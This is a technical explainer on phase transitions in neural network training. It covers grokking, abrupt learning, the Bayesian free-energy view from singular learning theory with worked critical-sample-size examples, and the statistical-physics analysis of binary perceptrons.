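# Phase transitions in neural network training: the trade-off between loss and generalisation error

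## What jumps during training, and the terms needed to discuss it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to make the function's outputs match a collection of examples. The match usually improves gradually, but some networks stay at one level of performance for thousands of steps and then quickly reach a much better one, with no change to the training procedure. Researchers often call such a jump a phase transition, a term from physics for changes such as water boiling or a heated magnet losing its magnetism. They disagree about what causes the jumps and whether the term fits.

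One explanation for the jumps is a trade-off between fit and simplicity. Some settings of the weights fit the training examples very closely but are complex, while others are simpler but fit less closely. When two solutions fit equally well, the simpler one tends to do better on new examples. On this account, a jump happens when the trade-off starts to favour a different group of settings.

### Two observed jumps

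Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, trained a small BERT-style network, a design from language processing, to fill in 7-by-7 grids of numbers with about 30% of the cells hidden. Every row in a grid was a mixture of the same two underlying rows, so the visible numbers could help predict the hidden ones. The network saw 256 new grids at each step. Its error stayed flat for a long stretch, dropped sharply around step 15,000 of 50,000, and ended near 0.004.

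The network's method changed at the drop. At step 4,000 it copied the visible numbers and put roughly zero in each hidden cell, which gave a mean squared error of about 0.22 on the hidden cells. By the end of training that error was about 0.013. The team also disabled the attention layers, the parts of the network that combine information from different cells, by forcing them to weigh all cells equally. Doing this before the drop made no difference, but doing it afterwards raised the error on hidden cells back to about 0.22.

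Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported the second, stranger jump in *Grokking*, where they trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, which uses the whole numbers from 0 to 96, x/y is the number that leaves remainder x when multiplied by y and then divided by 97. There are 9,312 possible division equations, and the network trained on a random half of them. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

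Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. On the other half, there was very little sign of success until step 100,000, and accuracy came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. The loss on these unseen equations got worse from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell. Power and colleagues named this grokking, meaning generalisation that arrives abruptly, long after the network has fitted its training data. The climb in accuracy took several hundred thousand steps, but it looks abrupt in the famous curve because the time axis is logarithmic.

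These are different events, and an explanation that works for one may fail for the other. With fresh data at every step, performance on training data is practically the same as performance on new data, so both improve together when the loss drops. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) notes this equivalence in a similar experiment. In the grokking run, the model had already fully learned the training data by the usual measure, and only its performance on unseen equations jumped.

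### Loss, error and the walk downhill

The training loss is the network's average error on its training data. The generalisation error is the expected loss on new data from the same source. Computing the generalisation error exactly would require knowing the source, so researchers estimate it by measuring the loss on examples held back from training. When a network memorises its training data, the training loss is low but the generalisation error stays high, as in the long middle stretch of the grokking run.

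Every possible setting of the weights is like a point on a map, with the training loss as the height of the ground there. The map has one dimension per weight, or around 400,000 dimensions even for the small grokking transformer. The gradient points in the direction where the ground rises most steeply, and training repeatedly takes a small step the opposite way. A critical point is a place where the gradient is zero, so the ground is level. It may be the bottom of a valley or a saddle, which slopes up in some directions and down in others. A network near a saddle can barely move, even though lower ground is close by.

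Computing the slope from all the data at every step is expensive. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes it from a small random batch instead. Each batch gives a slightly different answer, so the path jitters, and this batch noise can carry a network over a low ridge that would have stopped an exact descent. Power and colleagues found that such noise helped their networks generalise. (Both experiments above used Adam, a popular variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight.)

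Weight decay changes the ground itself. It adds a charge for large weights, which Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, write as

$$\text{total loss} = \text{training loss} + \beta \times \text{(sum of the squared weights)},$$

where β sets how heavy the charge is. With β at zero only the fit matters. With a very large β the lowest point is the useless network whose weights are all zero. The million-step grokking run used no weight decay at all, which is awkward for any account that makes weight decay essential to grokking.

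### From one network to all of them

SGD ends at a single point on the map. Bayesian statistics works instead with a probability distribution over the whole map. It begins with a prior, φ(w), which assigns each setting w of the weights a plausibility before any data arrive. After n examples with average loss L(w), each setting has the posterior weight

$$\varphi(w)\, e^{-nL(w)}.$$

Dividing these weights by their total over all settings gives the posterior probabilities. The exponential gives less weight to settings that fit worse, and this effect grows with n.

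Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, point out that in the Bayesian reading, the loss with weight decay equals the negative logarithm of the posterior, up to a constant. The penalty acts as a prior that favours weights near zero. The minimum of the penalised loss is therefore the single most probable setting of the weights, but the region around it is not necessarily the most probable region.

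### Phases and free energy

A phase is a region of weight space, usually around one critical point of the loss, where the networks all solve the task in the same way. The grid-copying networks belong to one phase and the grid-completing networks to another.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a model whose phases can be drawn on paper. It is a very small autoencoder, a network that has to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrower middle layer. With two units in the middle layer, the weights for each input can be plotted as an arrow in the plane, and in the main solutions the tips of the arrows form regular polygons. A phase is roughly the set of all weight settings whose polygon has a given number of corners. Even here, Chen and colleagues use the word "rather loosely". The mathematics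 works for almost any way of dividing up the space of possible weights, so the researcher has to choose borders that mean something, and nobody has a map of that space for a large network on which to draw them.

Although training returns a point, only regions can be compared by their probability, because any single point in a continuous space has probability zero. *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, an introduction to the Bayesian theory, explains that the neighbours of a good setting compute almost the same function.

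The free energy of a region W is minus the logarithm of its total posterior weight, before normalising:

$$F(W) = -\log \int_W \varphi(w)\, e^{-nL(w)}\, dw.$$

The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the posterior. An invented example shows how quantity can beat quality. Suppose one region contains 2 excellent settings with an average loss of 0.02, another contains 200 mediocre settings with an average loss of 0.05, and every setting has prior weight 1. With 100 examples the totals are

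$$2 \times e^{-2} \approx 0.27 \quad\text{against}\quad 200 \times e^{-5} \approx 1.35.$$

Each excellent setting has about 20 times the posterior weight of each mediocre one, but the mediocre region has a hundred times as many settings, so it holds 83% of the posterior. Its free energy is −0.30, compared with 1.31 for the excellent region.

When the data doubles to 200 examples, the totals become 0.037 for the excellent region and 0.009 for the mediocre one, so the excellent region holds 80% of the combined total. The two totals are equal at about 154 examples. This is the critical sample size, the number of training examples at which two phases have equal free energy. In a real network the settings form a continuum, so we measure their volume instead of counting them. The learning coefficient measures how fast the volume of nearby weights with almost the same loss shrinks as the allowed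 difference in loss shrinks.

The example also connects free energy with generalisation. *DSLT 2* gives the rule that the generalisation error of Bayesian prediction equals the average rise in free energy when one more example arrives. Below 154 examples the lowest free energy rises by 0.05 per example, and above it by 0.02. So the expected error on new data falls from about 0.05 to about 0.02 as the second region takes over, although neither region has itself improved. (Near the crossing both regions hold some of the posterior, so with so few examples the change is a rounded corner.)

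### First-order and second-order transitions

Physicists distinguish two common kinds of phase transition. In a first-order transition, two separate phases coexist, and measured quantities jump when the system switches between them. The standard example is water boiling at 100 °C, where the density drops by a factor of more than a thousand from liquid to vapour. Very clean water can also stay liquid somewhat above 100 °C. The liquid is then metastable, meaning that it is no longer the most stable phase but the system cannot leave it without crossing a barrier, in this case the energy needed to form the first bubbles.

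In a second-order transition, one phase changes continuously into another, but the rate of change shifts suddenly at the transition. As an iron magnet is heated, its magnetism weakens steadily, then faster and faster, until it reaches zero at a definite temperature and stays there with further heating. Strongly magnetised and unmagnetised states do not compete at any temperature, and no barrier separates them.

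Ziyin and Ueda carry both ideas over to networks with a definition in terms of derivatives. They treat the lowest achievable loss, weight decay included, as the free energy and watch how it responds as somebody turns up the weight decay. If its slope jumps, the transition is first-order. If the slope is continuous and the rate of change of the slope jumps, it is second-order. They worked with simplified linear networks, for which they could prove the results, and the outcome depended on depth:

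- With no hidden layer there was no transition.
- With one hidden layer, the size of the weights shrank continuously to zero at a weight decay of about 0.45, a second-order transition.
- With two hidden layers it fell at one stroke from a definite value to zero, at about 0.15, a first-order transition.

Beyond the transition the network outputs zero whatever the input. They also report the same pattern in experiments with nonlinear networks.

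### Time, examples and settings

In this literature, the horizontal axis of a graph that shows a jump may be training time (as in the grid experiment), the number of examples (as in the invented calculation above), or a setting the researcher chooses, such as the strength of weight decay. Much of the dispute about phase transitions in training comes from confusing these axes.

Power and colleagues varied training time, the amount of data and the training settings. The million-step curve shows the effect of time. To test the effect of data, they trained a network to compose rearrangements of five objects. When it had only 25 to 30% of the equations, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. Among the settings, weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed, compared with most of the other adjustments they tried. The three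 axes clearly affect one another, but this does not make them interchangeable.

Ersoy and colleagues give a clear example of a jump that occurs as a setting changes. They took a classifier of handwritten digits and repeatedly raised β slightly, training the network until it settled each time. The error jumped at five values of β, and at each jump the network lost the ability to recognise particular digits. Each point on their graph is a network that has finished training, so the jumps show how the best available solution depends on β. They do not show that a network trained once, at a fixed β, will pass through the same five stages.

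Chen and colleagues distinguish Bayesian transitions, which are jumps of the posterior as the number of examples n grows, from dynamical transitions, which are jumps during SGD. The two are easy to confuse, but the paper states that there is no necessary relation between them. The posterior can shift its weight between regions of parameter space however far apart they are, whereas SGD has to move through the space between them and may be blocked by a barrier of high loss.

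In the grokking experiment on division, the number of examples was the same at step 1,000 as at step 1,000,000, so the posterior and the phase with the lowest free energy were the same too. If free energy explains the jump, the network must have started in a phase with higher free energy and taken most of the run to leave it, like the overheated water. That explanation depends on how SGD moves between phases, which the definition of free energy doesn't cover. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026) describes the relation between SGD and Bayesian sampling as a long-standing open question.

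There are three competing explanations for the jumps. On the Bayesian view, each phase has a free energy that combines how well it fits the data with how complex it is, and a jump occurs when a different phase comes to have the lowest free energy. The statistical-physics view compares the training error of a class of networks with the number of networks that achieve it. A jump occurs where the lower error of a rarer class begins to outweigh the greater number of networks in a more common one. On the dynamical view, the jump results from the path the optimiser takes, because training is slow wherever the gradient is almost zero and speeds up once the weights reach a steeper descent. However, *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) describes the general cause of these slow stretches as still unclear.

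## The Bayesian view: the phase with the lowest free energy wins

The Bayesian explanation is based on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed over about twenty years. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, and his colleagues later applied it to deep learning. AXRP's *31* (2024), a podcast interview with Murfet, describes singular learning theory as a theory of Bayesian statistics broad enough to cover deep networks.

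The Bayesian view explains the jumps using only two numbers for each phase. L is the lowest expected loss of any network in the phase, and the learning coefficient λ measures how complex the phase's best networks are. When the number of examples n is large, L, λ and n together give the phase's approximate free energy.

### Complexity as a volume

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) approaches complexity through a plain question: "how many parameters are almost as good as the best parameter?" (A parameter here means one complete setting of the weights.) Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, make the question exact. Take the best setting in a phase, and let V(ε) be the volume of the settings around it whose loss is less than ε higher. As ε shrinks towards zero, this volume follows the law

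$$V(\varepsilon) \sim c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \varepsilon)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, c is a constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out and the volume is proportional to ε^λ.

A network with a single weight w illustrates what λ measures. If the loss is w², the settings with loss within ε of the minimum lie between −√ε and √ε, a stretch of length 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the stretch has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. When ε is 0.0001, the lengths are 0.02 and 0.2, so the flatter basin has ten times as much room for nearly perfect settings. This ratio grows as ε shrinks.

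A solution with a low λ counts as simple because fewer digits of its weights matter, so it takes less information to write down. Lau and colleagues express this in bits. Each time the tolerance is halved, specifying the weights takes about λ more bits.

A steeper loss changes c but not λ. If the loss is 100w² instead of w², the range of w with loss below ε is ten times shorter for every ε, but it still shrinks as √ε, so λ stays at 1/2.

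### Why λ is lower in neural networks

Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the loss curves upwards in every direction around the best parameters. Fitting a straight line to points is the usual example. Near the best setting of d weights, the loss is roughly quadratic, so the settings with loss within ε of the minimum form an ellipsoid whose radii all shrink as √ε. Its volume shrinks as ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 everywhere in a regular model.

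Neural networks are not regular. Many use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. The loss is therefore constant along some directions in weight space, and these directions add nothing to λ.

Counting the effective dimensions and halving the result is a helpful way to picture λ for a single valley, but the volume law gives a different answer where two valleys cross. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* introduces the idea with this kind of count: in a ten-dimensional weight space, a valley leaves nine effective dimensions, and a point where two valleys cross has eight.

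Take the loss w₁²w₂², which is zero along both axes. Inside the square from −1 to 1, the area within ε of zero is

$$4\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\varepsilon\right).$$

The exponent is 1/2, the same as for a single valley, and the crossing changes only the logarithmic term, where m = 2. The area is still larger, at 0.22 for ε = 0.0001, compared with 0.04 for the single valley w₁². If the loss is quadratic in the other eight directions, each adds 1/2 to λ, so λ is 4.5 and the effective dimension is nine, not eight.

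For more complicated losses, *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024) describes a general method for finding λ. A theorem of algebraic geometry guarantees that, near each point, there are new coordinates in which the loss looks like a product of powers of the coordinates. The exponents then give λ. If the curvature is zero in some direction at a best setting, and the prior is positive there, λ is less than d/2.

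Jeffreys' prior, a traditional choice, is zero exactly at these degenerate points, and Watanabe notes that with this prior λ is at least d/2. So the simplicity advantage depends on both the network and a prior that is nonzero at those points.

λ can be much lower than in a regular model of the same size. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) studied a network that multiplies its input by two matrices in turn. When both are 100 by 100, the network has 20,000 weights, but only the 10,000 entries of their product affect the output. The theoretical λ is 5,000, compared with 10,000 for a regular model. Researchers estimate λ numerically by changing the weights at random and measuring how much the loss rises. A curve fitted to Lakkapragada's estimates gives about 4,440.

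### From volume to free energy

To calculate a phase's free energy, split the exponential factor in each setting's posterior weight into two parts,

$$e^{-nL(w)} = e^{-nL} \times e^{-n(L(w)-L)}.$$

The left-hand part is the same for the whole phase. The right-hand part is close to 1 where a setting's loss is well within 1/n of the best, and close to zero where it is several times 1/n worse. Adding up the right-hand parts therefore comes to roughly the volume at tolerance 1/n, multiplied by the prior density φ. With m = 1, the volume law gives

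$$\text{total posterior weight} \approx e^{-nL} \times \text{constant} \times n^{-\lambda},$$

and taking minus the logarithm gives

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n + \text{constant}.$$

The term nL is the penalty for imperfect fit, which grows in proportion to the amount of data, and λ log n is the penalty for complexity, which grows far more slowly. Physicists would call these the energy and entropy terms. If m is greater than 1, there is also a term −(m−1) log log n, which is often left out because it grows so slowly.

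For a pure power law, we can compute the sum exactly, and the constant is −log(φ·c·Γ(λ+1)), where Γ(λ+1) equals λ! when λ is a whole number. The constant includes everything about the basin that λ leaves out, including its steepness and the prior.

This derivation treats the average loss on the data as if it equalled the expected loss. The two differ by chance, and the difference is hard to control near a degenerate point. Watanabe (2006), in *Singularities in Learning Theory*, states a theorem that addresses this problem. Under certain smoothness conditions, the remaining random part converges to a fixed distribution as n grows, while λ log n keeps growing.

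For a regular model, λ = d/2 and the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for choosing between separate models. Liam Carroll, who wrote a well-known introduction to the theory, gives an example with 61 points scattered around a parabola. The parabola has the lowest, and therefore best, score at 62.8, compared with 63.1 for a straight line and 64.8 for a cubic. The cubic fits slightly better than the parabola, but not by enough to offset the penalty for its extra coefficient.

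The comparison a statistician makes between separate models also takes place within the weight space of a single neural network, because a large network contains many smaller ones. For example, a network with 100 hidden units, 97 of which are switched off, computes exactly what a three-unit network computes. Watanabe's web page *Phase Transition in Machine Learning* identifies these embedded smaller models with the singularities, or degenerate points, of the larger one.

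To compare them, Watanabe divides the prior into K pieces, each covering one region. Every piece has its own L and λ, and therefore its own free energy. The free energy of the whole space can't be higher than the lowest of these, and it can't be lower by more than log K. Even with a thousand regions, log K is only about 7, whereas the terms nL run into the hundreds or thousands once n is large. So, to leading order,

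$$F_n \approx \min_k \{\, nL_k + \lambda_k \log n \,\}.$$

This is the exact sense in which the phase with the lowest free energy wins.

### The critical sample size

Suppose that phase A is simple and phase B fits better. Write ΔL, Δλ and Δc for the differences in loss, learning coefficient and constant, each taken as B minus A. The two phases have equal free energy when

$$n\,\Delta L + \Delta\lambda\,\log n + \Delta c = 0.$$

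The n that solves this equation is the critical sample size.

If the constants are equal (Δc = 0), a jump to lower loss needs a higher λ, because ΔL is negative and Δλ must be positive for the terms to cancel. If B both fitted better and were simpler, it would have the lower free energy at every sample size, and no transition would occur. The theory therefore makes a testable prediction that loss should fall and complexity should rise together at a transition.

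However, the prediction depends on the assumption about the constants. The earlier invented example, with its 2 excellent and 200 mediocre settings, had no learning coefficients, so the whole difference in complexity came from the constant, with Δc = log 100 ≈ 4.6. A real transition with no change in λ would therefore mean that Δc was large enough to matter, not that the theory was wrong. Researchers seldom know the size of Δc.

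### Generalisation error is the slope of free energy

The rule that the generalisation error equals the average rise in free energy has a short proof. Let Z_n be the total unnormalised posterior weight after n examples. Let the loss be minus the logarithm of the probability that a network assigns to the correct answer. Bayesian prediction averages the networks' probabilities, weighting each by its network's posterior probability. Bayesian prediction therefore assigns example n+1 the probability Z_(n+1)/Z_n, because the new example multiplies each network's weight by the probability that network gave the example.

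Minus the logarithm of this ratio is the loss on the new example, and it is also the rise in free energy. Averaging over all the data that might have come up gives

$$E[G_n] = E[F_{n+1}] - E[F_n],$$

where G_n is the generalisation error after n examples. (Watanabe subtracts the part of the loss that comes from randomness in the source, which no network could avoid. This shifts every value by the same amount.) Putting in the free energy formula for one phase gives

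$$G \approx L + \lambda\,\log\frac{n+1}{n} \approx L + \frac{\lambda}{n}.$$

The slope of an approximate formula can be wrong, because the small terms it ignores can have large slopes. Watanabe's 2006 paper proves the λ/n result as a separate theorem, under an additional condition, for the case where some setting of the weights reproduces the source perfectly.

L and λ/n are the two parts of the generalisation error, so the trade-off is between a low L and a low λ/n, not between loss and generalisation error. With few examples, λ/n is large, and a simple phase with a mediocre fit predicts best. As n grows, λ/n shrinks, and the quality of the fit determines which phase predicts best.

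In Watanabe's 2024 review, the training error is approximately L + (λ − 2ν)/n, where ν, the singular fluctuation, measures how much the fit to each training example varies across the posterior. For a regular model that can exactly match the distribution that generated the data, λ and ν both equal d/2, so the training error is d/(2n) below L and the generalisation error is d/(2n) above it. This gap between the two errors is ordinary overfitting, and it shrinks with more data.

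All of this applies to predictions averaged over the posterior. The same review gives a formula for a posterior that has been sharpened or flattened by raising the likelihood to a power other than 1, and in that case the generalisation error also depends on ν. SGD does not average over the posterior, so λ/n alone does not guarantee how well a trained network will do on new data.

### Why the posterior moves late

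In another invented example, phase A has L = 0.10 and λ = 2, phase B has L = 0.05 and λ = 5, and the constants are equal.

| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | B's share of the posterior | Error in A | Error in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 14.2 | 23.5 | 0.01% | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 200 | 30.6 | 36.5 | 0.3% | 0.110 | 0.075 |
| 300 | 41.4 | 43.5 | 11% | 0.107 | 0.067 |
| 352 | 46.9 | 46.9 | 50% | 0.106 | 0.064 |
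| 400 | 52.0 | 50.0 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.063 |
| 500 | 62.4 | 56.1 | 99.8% | 0.104 | 0.060 |

Phases A and B predict equally well at 60 examples, and B predicts better after that. But B has only about 0.01% of the posterior probability at 60 examples, and still almost none at 200, where its error is a third lower than A's. The posterior shifts from A to B at about 352 examples, where the generalisation error drops from about 0.106 to 0.064. This drop is spread over about a hundred examples.

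Watanabe makes the general point that the posterior automatically selects the region with the lowest free energy, which is not the region with the lowest generalisation error, and he writes on his web page that this is not a paradox.

This is because the free energy at n is the sum of the errors at each example up to n. A complex phase predicts badly at first, when there are too few data to determine its weights. By example 60, B's accumulated loss is 9.3 higher than A's. After that, B gains at most 0.05 per example and needs nearly 300 more examples to make up the difference.

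The size of the delay follows from the two formulas. With equal constants, the errors cross at n = Δλ/|ΔL|, which is 60 here. The free energies cross where n/log n = 60, so the posterior moves later by a factor of log n, or about 5.9 in this example. Per example, the complexity term is λ log n / n in the free energy but only λ/n in the generalisation error.

As n increases, B can overtake A only if B's free energy rises more slowly than A's. The rate of that rise is the generalisation error, so in this theory prediction improves when the posterior moves from A to B. Watanabe pictures learning in a deep network as a series of such drops in generalisation error, with the posterior moving from one singularity to the next and never reaching a regular point, even with a huge sample. He also sees a practical drawback, since the jumps make it hard to tell whether learning has gone wrong.

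### Transitions on a line and in small networks

Carroll built examples simple enough to check by direct calculation. One has a single weight and the loss

$$K(w) = (w+1)^2(w-1)^4,$$

which is zero at w = −1 and at w = 1. The basin at −1 is shaped like a square, with λ = 1/2. The basin at 1 is shaped like a fourth power, with λ = 1/4. They fit equally well, so the flatter one holds more of the posterior at every sample size.

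He then raised the floor of the flatter basin by 0.1, so that one basin was flatter and the other more accurate. With few examples the flatter basin still held more of the posterior, but at about 17 examples the more accurate basin began to hold more, which is a first-order transition in the number of examples.

For a second-order transition, Carroll kept the number of examples out of it and used a setting θ that slides the basins together:

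$$K(w;\theta) = (w+1-\theta)^2(w-1+\theta)^4.$$

As θ rises from 0 to 1, the two low points move towards the origin. At θ = 1 they merge, the loss becomes w⁶, and λ is 1/6. There is no barrier to cross because the gap between the phases has closed.

*Singular Learning Theory (SLT)* dates Carroll's earlier experiments with neural networks to his master's thesis of October 2021, which Murfet supervised. He used two-layer ReLU networks with two inputs and two or three hidden units, and varied the true function that generated the data. For each true function, he drew four sets of 20,000 samples from the posterior. He did not use gradient descent, so the results concern only the posterior.

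In one experiment, the true function was a network with two hidden units whose weight vectors pointed in different directions. Carroll rotated the vectors towards each other until they coincided, at an angle θ of π/2, or about 1.57 radians. A single unit could then compute the same function as both. The network being sampled also had two units, so it could represent this function either by sharing it between them or by switching one off and doubling the other's output.

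When the arrows coincided, almost the whole posterior lay in the phase with one unit switched off. This one-unit phase already held the larger share from θ ≈ 1.26, when the arrows were still about 36 degrees apart and no one-unit network could match the true function exactly. The one-unit solution was slightly wrong, but it needed only 5 parameters, compared with 9 for the exact solution.

This is the trade-off in the free energy formula, except that Carroll held n fixed and reduced the excess loss by rotating the arrows, while the invented example held the losses fixed and increased n. Using half the parameter count in place of λ gives a difference of 2 between the phases, so the one-unit phase should take over once its excess loss falls below about 2 log n / n, which would be 0.014 with 1,000 examples.

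Another experiment used three hidden units with arrows 120 degrees apart, which cancel when they are equally long. In that case, a network with all three arrows reversed can compute the same function. The two arrangements therefore fit equally well, but the posterior samples concentrated on one. Carroll suspected, though he called this speculative, that the arrangements had the same λ and differed only in finer details of their geometry. If so, the constant would determine which one the posterior favoured.

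He then lengthened one arrow in the true function. At about twice its original length, the arrangement that held little of the posterior disappeared from the samples. He counted this as a second-order transition because a phase had ceased to exist. The result fits Ziyin and Ueda's definition only loosely, because that definition depends on the lowest free energy, which would barely change when a phase that never held much of the posterior disappears.

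The rotation experiment is the stronger evidence. It shows the posterior of a real, if tiny, network concentrating on a simpler and slightly wrong solution rather than an exact one. But Carroll identified the phases from where the samples lay and did not measure the phases' free energies. The prior also favoured weights near zero, which helps a phase with a unit switched off. The result held under a flatter prior, but sampling became unstable with that prior.

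### How far the formula can be trusted

The most immediate difficulty is that the short version of the formula drops the constant term. Many readers first meet the trade-off between loss and λ in Carroll's case, but L and λ alone can't reproduce its transition at 17 examples. The loss gap is 0.1 and the gap in λ is 0.25. Since 0.1n is greater than 0.25 log n for every n, the formula without constants predicts no transition. Including the widths of the two basins adds a constant of about 1.06 to the λ side and puts the transition near 18 examples. At that point, the constant offsets more of the loss difference than the λ term does.

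The invented example with phases A and B is just as sensitive. Even if both phases had the same c and the same prior density, their different values of Γ(λ+1) would move the critical sample size from 352 to about 249. A further factor of 150 between the volumes, which is modest in a space with thousands of dimensions, would move it by about another hundred examples.

The formula gives a typical critical sample size, but the actual value varies between data sets because the free energies depend on the average loss over the examples drawn. A data set that happens to favour A will delay the transition. If the difference between the two phases' losses on a single example has a standard deviation of 0.3, ordinary variation between data sets shifts the critical sample size in the worked example by more than a hundred in either direction.

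The volume law is also only a statement about the limit. Consider the loss w⁴ + 0.01w². Very close to zero the square dominates, so λ is 1/2. But for tolerances well above 0.0001 the fourth power dominates, and the volume behaves as if λ were 1/4. Since the relevant tolerance is 1/n, a posterior based on a few hundred examples reflects the 1/4, and the official λ only takes over somewhere beyond 10,000. (Carroll's raised basin has the same feature. Lifting it also gives its floor a slight curve, so in the strict limit both basins have λ = 1/2.)

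This is a serious worry for large networks. In a 2024 review, Watanabe notes that even a huge sample is far from infinite for a deep network, and so expects phase transitions, because the posterior has not yet settled on the best solution. But if the sample is that far from infinite, there is equally reason to doubt that a formula for the infinite-sample limit will predict exactly where the transitions occur.

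Finally, the theorems assume that the loss is an analytic function of the weights, meaning that it equals a convergent power series around every point. A ReLU unit has a kink at zero, so the loss of a ReLU network need not be analytic, and λ may then have no strict definition. Carroll's experiments have this problem, which is why he counted parameters instead. Watanabe has since proved that the free energy of a ReLU network is at most a fit term plus log n times half the number of parameters in the smallest network that computes the true function. This upper bound can't locate a transition, because a transition depends on the difference between two free energies.

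In *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, Carroll writes that the core theorems are rigorous, but their implications for modern deep learning are "still speculative".

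## The statistical-physics view: training error against the number of networks that fit

The free energy formula applies to a network of fixed size that receives more and more data. Around 1990, physicists studied a different limit, in which the number of weights N and the number of examples P grow together at a fixed ratio α = P/N. They found that the generalisation error can then jump as α passes a particular value. Géza Györgyi described such a jump in 1990 for a network whose weights have only two possible values. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) developed a general theory of networks that learn under random noise.

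An exact jump needs a very large system. Water boils at a sharp temperature because even a glassful has about 10²⁵ molecules, whereas the average behaviour of a few molecules changes smoothly. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues explain in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* that the data have to grow with the network, because if the network size N grows while the number of examples P stays fixed, there are soon too few examples for the network to learn anything.

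*Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* (Kinzel, 1997) attributes the jumps to a competition between training error and entropy, the logarithm of the number of networks with a given generalisation error. Networks that generalise poorly vastly outnumber those that generalise well, but each new example rules out a larger fraction of the poor ones than of the good ones. The error jumps when this elimination outweighs the poor networks' advantage in number.

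### A perceptron with weights of plus or minus one

The standard example is the perceptron, the simplest neural network. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total. A "teacher" perceptron labels random inputs, and a "student" perceptron has to match those labels. Each has N weights, all +1 or −1, so there are 2^N possible students, one of which is identical to the teacher.

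The overlap R measures how similar a student is to the teacher. It is 1 if all their weights agree and 0 if half of them do, so the fraction of wrong weights is (1−R)/2. When the inputs have no preferred direction, the generalisation error depends only on the angle between the two sets of weights:

$$\varepsilon(R) = \frac{\arccos R}{\pi}.$$

Counting the ways to choose which weights are wrong gives about e^{N s(R)} students with overlap R, where

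$$s(R) = -\frac{1+R}{2}\ln\frac{1+R}{2} - \frac{1-R}{2}\ln\frac{1-R}{2}.$$

A student with error ε labels one random example correctly with probability 1−ε, and all αN of them with probability (1−ε)^{αN}. The expected number of students at overlap R that fit all the training data is therefore about

$$\exp\Big\{N\big[s(R) + \alpha \ln(1-\varepsilon(R))\big]\Big\}.$$

The teacher always fits its own labels. It is the only student at R = 1, where the bracket is zero, so zero is the value the bracket must exceed at other values of R. The table shows the bracket for three values of α.

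| Error | Wrong weights | Entropy s | Bracket at α = 1 | At α = 1.3 | At α = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 0.037 | −0.014 | −0.029 | −0.045 |
| 0.10 | 2.4% | 0.115 | 0.010 | −0.022 | −0.054 |
| 0.20 | 9.5% | 0.315 | 0.092 | 0.025 | −0.042 |
| 0.30 | 20.6% | 0.509 | 0.152 | 0.045 | −0.062 |
| 0.40 | 34.5% | 0.645 | 0.134 | −0.019 | −0.173 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.000 | −0.208 | −0.416 |

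The formula multiplies these small numbers by N before taking the exponential. With 1,000 weights, the expected number of wrong students that fit the data is more than 10¹⁸ for 1,300 examples and less than 10⁻¹¹ for 1,600.

Away from the teacher, the largest value of the bracket reaches zero at α ≈ 1.448. The last large group of wrong students have 15% of their weights wrong and an error of about 0.255. Beyond this point, only the teacher remains in the calculation, so the error jumps from about 0.255 to zero.

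The error can't shrink gradually because there are too few students close to the teacher. At α = 1, the bracket is already negative for errors below about 0.085. Haussler and colleagues describe the surviving students as lying in a ring around the teacher, separated from it by an empty gap. The transition is first-order because the two kinds of solution coexist with almost nothing between them.

Mathematicians confirmed parts of this picture early on. Baum and Lyuu proved in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* that a student that fits the data is almost certain to be the teacher at α = 2.0821. Lyuu and Rivin then lowered the figure to 1.44797, the threshold given by the count above, in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*. Haussler and colleagues derived a bound on the whole learning curve for any method that finds a student with no training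 errors.

An older approach, Vapnik–Chervonenkis theory, bounds the error by roughly N/P for any task. The smallest possible nonzero error for this perceptron is about 0.64/√N, so the bound guarantees perfect generalisation only once P is around N^{3/2}. The statistical-physics calculation gives perfect generalisation with P of order N, because it uses the number of students at each level of error, not just the total.

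### Why the exact jump comes earlier

The exact threshold for a typical training set is about 1.245. Haussler and colleagues report that physicists obtained this value with the replica method, and that exhaustive computer searches of perceptrons with up to 32 weights agreed with it.

The simple calculation, which physicists call annealed, gives a higher value because it averages the number of surviving students over all possible training sets. Suppose that one training set in a thousand leaves a million wrong students and the rest leave none. The average is a thousand, but the typical number is zero. Students with similar weights tend to pass or fail together, so an unusual training set can leave a very large cluster of them. In the column for α = 1.3, more than 10¹⁸ wrong students survive on average in a network of 1,000 weights, but in the exact theory a typical training set leaves only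 the teacher.

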